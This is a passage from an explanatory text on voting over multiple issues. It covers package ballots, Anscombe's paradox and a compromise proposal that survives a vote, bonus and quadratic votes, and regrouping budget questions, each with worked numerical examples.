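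A drawback of voting on packages is that it creates new opportunities for strategic voting. Voter 3 wants the court alone and ranks the pool alone second. By ranking the pool alone last instead, voter 3 can cut that option's Borda score from 12 to 10, so the court alone wins with 11. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that no method of choosing among whole combinations, except a dictatorship, can avoid this problem entirely.

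The number of combinations is a more obvious obstacle. Brams and colleagues think eight combinations, the number that three issues produce, is about the most that people can reasonably rank. They suggest splitting long ballots into small packages. If the 28 propositions on California's 1990 ballot had been grouped into about ten packages of two or three, voters would have faced some 60 to 90 combinations instead of 28 separate questions. They also suggest stricter rules for which propositions reach the ballot.

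### Who decides which issues belong together?

Brams and colleagues admit that finding principles for forming the packages would be difficult, but they don't think the problem is insurmountable. Surveys could help by showing which issues voters see as linked. In the 2004 survey described earlier, far more respondents saw a link between taxes and education spending than between same-sex marriage and adoption, although the second pair sounds at least as closely related. An official who grouped issues by subject would probably make the mistake of separating the first pair and combining the second.

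Splitting linked issues across packages brings back the original problem. Putting unrelated issues in the same package makes ballots longer without helping anyone, and it removes the protection that separate majority votes on those issues give sincere voters.

Combining issues into a single bill that voters can only accept or reject can prevent collective mistakes, but it can also pass measures that majorities oppose. Riker and Brams's three voters would have passed all six issues unanimously as one bill, since each of them gets 2 if everything passes and 0 if everything fails. But suppose five voters cast the ballots NYY, YNY, YYN, NNN and NNN. Each issue fails 2–3 when voted on separately. If each voter cares equally about the three issues, a bill containing all three passes 3–2, because each of the first three voters likes two of its parts. Whoever writes the bill can therefore get the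 measures passed or defeated by majority vote, by bundling or separating them.

### A compromise that a majority accepts

In the mirror image of this example, Anscombe's paradox, five voters cast the ballots YNN, NYN, NNY, YYY and YYY. Majority voting on each issue produces YYY, which would lose a final vote 2–3. In *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote*, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2023) look for a combination that would survive such a vote and stay as close as possible to the majority on each issue. A voter supports a proposal if they agree with more than half of its answers, opposes it if they disagree with more than half, and otherwise abstains.

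They prove that some proposal always agrees with the majority combination on more than half of the issues and has at least as many supporters as opponents. Unless voters split evenly on every issue, some such proposal has strictly more supporters. In Anscombe's example, YYN would pass 4–1, with only the NNY voter opposed.

The proof uses two thought experiments about a randomly drawn proposal. We can reword the issues so that the majority combination is yes on everything, and consider all the proposals with more yeses than noes. A proposal's *lead* is its number of yeses minus its number of noes. Its *match* with a voter is the number of issues on which they agree minus the number on which they disagree.

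1. In the first experiment, each voter adds their match with the proposal to a running total. The average total can't be negative, because the proposals lean toward yes on every issue and at least half of the voters do too.
2. In the second experiment, each voter adds the proposal's lead if they support it and subtracts the lead if they oppose it. The total is the lead multiplied by the number of supporters minus opponents.
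3. For any voter, reversing a proposal's answers on the issues where that voter says no swaps its lead and its match. This pairs up the proposals the voter supports. Over those proposals, the voter's matches and the leads therefore add up to the same number.
4. For proposals the voter opposes, reversing the answers where that voter says yes swaps the two numbers and changes their signs. Over those proposals, the matches add up to minus the leads.
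5. The two experiments therefore have the same average, which isn't negative. Every lead is positive, so at least one proposal must have as many supporters as opponents.

Anscombe's example has four such proposals. YYY has a lead of 3 and loses by one vote, so it contributes −3 to the second experiment. YYN, YNY and NYY each have a lead of 1 and win by three votes, so together they contribute 9. The sum is 6. In the first experiment, YYY matches nine of the fifteen answers and misses six, for a total of 3. Each of the others matches eight and misses seven, for a total of 1. The sum is again 6.

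Constantinescu and Wattenhofer turn the argument into a fast method for finding a suitable proposal, but looking for one closer to the majority's views is much harder. With five issues, for instance, the theorem guarantees a proposal that agrees with the majority on three. They show that it is NP-hard to decide whether a suitable proposal can agree with the majority on even one more issue than the theorem guarantees.

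The argument starts with a larger version of Anscombe's example, where each issue has one voter who wants only that issue, and the number of voters who want everything is one less than the number of issues. Any proposal closer to yes on everything than the guaranteed distance loses by one vote, because all the single-issue voters oppose it. Adding *n* copies of this electorate to any *n* ballots puts each closer proposal *n* votes behind, so it avoids defeat only if all *n* original voters support it. Deciding whether any proposal that close to the majority outcome has their unanimous support is NP-hard. As with the search for a Condorcet winner, this difficulty matters little on a ballot of ordinary length.

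The guarantee is also limited because supporting a proposal here means preferring it to its exact opposite, so a proposal that survives may still lose to another. For example, YYN wins its final vote 4–1 but would lose 2–3 to YYY, because a majority wants the third issue to pass. The group must also choose among YYN, YNY and NYY, which do equally well in the final vote.

The method needs only ordinary yes-or-no ballots, an advantage over voting on packages. But it assumes that voters have separable preferences and care equally about every issue. It also lets votes on one issue affect the result on another, and by the theorem of Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou, no such rule can be strategy-proof for all separable voters if every combination can win.

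### Extra votes for the issues that matter most

Suppose 60 of a town's 100 voters mildly favor a new quarry, and the 40 who live beside it strongly oppose it. The quarry passes 60–40, but if it is worth 1 to each supporter and −4 to each opponent, its total value is −100.

In *A Simple Scheme to Improve the Efficiency of Referenda*, Casella and Gelman (2008) propose giving each voter one regular vote on every issue and one bonus vote to use on any of them. Suppose the town also votes on a library, which the 60 care about more than the quarry. If the 60 use their bonus votes on the library and the 40 use theirs against the quarry, the quarry fails 60–80.

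In the basic model, voters' preferences on the issues are independent, the electorate is large, and supporters feel as strongly as opponents on average. When intensities follow the same distribution on every issue, the only equilibrium of the kind studied is for everyone to cast their bonus vote on the issue they care about most. If one issue attracts more bonus votes than another, a single vote on it is less likely to be pivotal. For example, a bonus vote might count the same as a regular vote, with 60% of voters using theirs on one issue and 40% on another. A voter should then use theirs on the first issue only if they care about it at least 13% more than the second.

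In the basic model, the bonus vote always improves on majority voting if its value isn't too large. Casella and Gelman compare the two systems by how much better each does than deciding every issue by a coin toss. With two issues and intensities spread evenly from zero to some maximum, their formula gives a gain of about 5% when a bonus vote counts as much as a regular one. The gain disappears when it counts as much as six regular votes, because the extra influence on one issue no longer makes up for the added uncertainty on the other.

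In that model, the gain per person also shrinks toward zero as the electorate grows, as does majority voting's advantage over a coin toss. Bonus votes help more in cases like the quarry, where one side feels more strongly. Casella and Gelman prove that if voters split evenly and the more intense side has more voters at the high end of the scale, bonus votes improve on majority voting in any large electorate, whatever a bonus vote is worth. They cite a study of more than 800 California ballot propositions, which found that electorates were typically split evenly.

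The scheme requires only one more piece of information and never gives separable voters a reason to vote against what they want. But voters can still choose strategically where to use the bonus vote. If 21 of the quarry's supporters foresaw the result and moved their bonus votes, the quarry would pass 81–80.

A bonus vote also shows only which issue a voter cares about most, not how strongly they care about it. If the quarry's opponents would each lose only 1.2 and cared even less about the library, they would cast the same ballots and block a quarry with a total value of 12.

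### Storable votes, quadratic voting and linked decisions

Bonus votes are a simple version of storable votes, which give each voter a stock of votes to spread over several decisions. Casella and Gelman report that in earlier experiments they ran with Thomas Palfrey, subjects cast more votes when they had more at stake and usually did better than under majority voting.

With storable votes, people may be tempted to put all their votes on a single issue. Quadratic voting discourages this by charging n² credits for n votes on an issue. A voter with 25 credits could cast five votes on one issue, or four on one and three on another, since 16 + 9 = 25. The third vote on an issue takes 5 credits and the fourth takes 7, so each further vote is worth casting only for someone who cares enough about that issue. If votes are equally likely to matter on both issues, voters do best by casting them in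 proportion to how much they care about each.

Quadratic voting can use money instead of a fixed budget of credits, but then people with more money can buy more influence. Casella and Macé conclude that vote trading and vote markets are typically inefficient, but that results are more encouraging when voters can move their own votes between issues. They think a modest but reliable improvement over majority rule is a realistic goal.

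Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein's 2007 method of linking decisions limits how many issues voters may claim to feel strongly about. Suppose an organizer knows that people feel strongly about one issue in four on average. With 20 issues, each voter must mark exactly five as important, and those votes count for more. As the number of issues grows, the share that each voter really feels strongly about gets closer to the quota, so honest ballots fit the rules better and the result approaches the best possible one. But the organizer needs to know in advance how strongly people tend to feel, and Casella and Gelman consider the method too complex and demanding to use in practice.

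These methods are designed for separate decisions. In the pool-and-court vote, suppose voters 1 and 2 back the pool with their bonus votes, voters 3 and 4 back the court, and voter 5 uses a bonus vote on either. One facility then passes 6–2 and the other 5–2, instead of 3–2 each. The town still builds both, the outcome that four of the five voters like least. Extra votes let people express how much they want the pool, but not that they want it only if the town doesn't build a court.

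### Changing the questions

A group can also keep majority voting and change what it votes on. In 1974, for example, the United States Congress switched from setting its budget one program at a time to voting on total spending first. Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi study when such a change leaves voters better off in *Voting on multiple issues* (2019). Their issues are amounts instead of yes-or-no questions, so majority voting picks the median amount.

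Suppose three legislators have these ideal budgets, in billions of dollars.

| | Education | Defense | Total | Education minus defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator 1 | 2 | 10 | 12 | −8 |
| Legislator 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Legislator 3 | 9 | 3 | 12 | 6 |
| Median | 4 | 4 | 12 | 0 |

If the legislators vote on education and defense separately, they spend 4 on each. If they vote on the total and then on the difference between the two, they spend 6 on each. Legislators 1 and 3 both find the second budget closer to their ideal. It is also much closer to the average ideal budget, which is 5 for education and about 5.7 for defense.

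Gershkov and colleagues measure welfare by the squared distance between the result and each voter's ideal. They show that when voters' ideal amounts for two programs are independent, some regrouping of the questions usually does better than voting on each program. If the ideal amounts also follow the same log-concave (roughly bell-shaped) distribution, deciding the total first achieves at least 88% of the highest possible welfare in a very large electorate.

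But voting on the total first can make the result worse. Gershkov and colleagues give an example with two programs. For each program, independently, 40% of voters want to spend nothing, 30% want to spend 0.45 and 30% want to spend 1. The median for each program is 0.45, close to the average of 0.435, but the median total is 1, well above the average total of 0.87.

This remedy doesn't encourage strategic voting. Voters in the model care only about how far the result is from their ideal, so their preferences are separable whether they vote on the two programs or on the total and the difference. Sincere voting is therefore best for each of them in both cases.

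Rewording yes-or-no questions can also help, even when preferences are nonseparable. The town could ask voters whether to build exactly one facility and, on the same ballot, whether to build the pool. Voters 1 to 4 say yes to the first question, which passes 4–1. Voters 1, 2 and 5 say yes to the second, which passes 3–2. The town builds only the pool, the Condorcet winner, without collecting rankings or holding a second round. Nobody in either majority regrets their vote after seeing the other result.

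But if the second question is about the court instead of the pool, voters 3, 4 and 5 say yes, and the town builds only the court. Whoever writes the questions can therefore pick the winner, as the chair of a sequential vote could by choosing which facility came first, and both versions of the ballot look equally fair.
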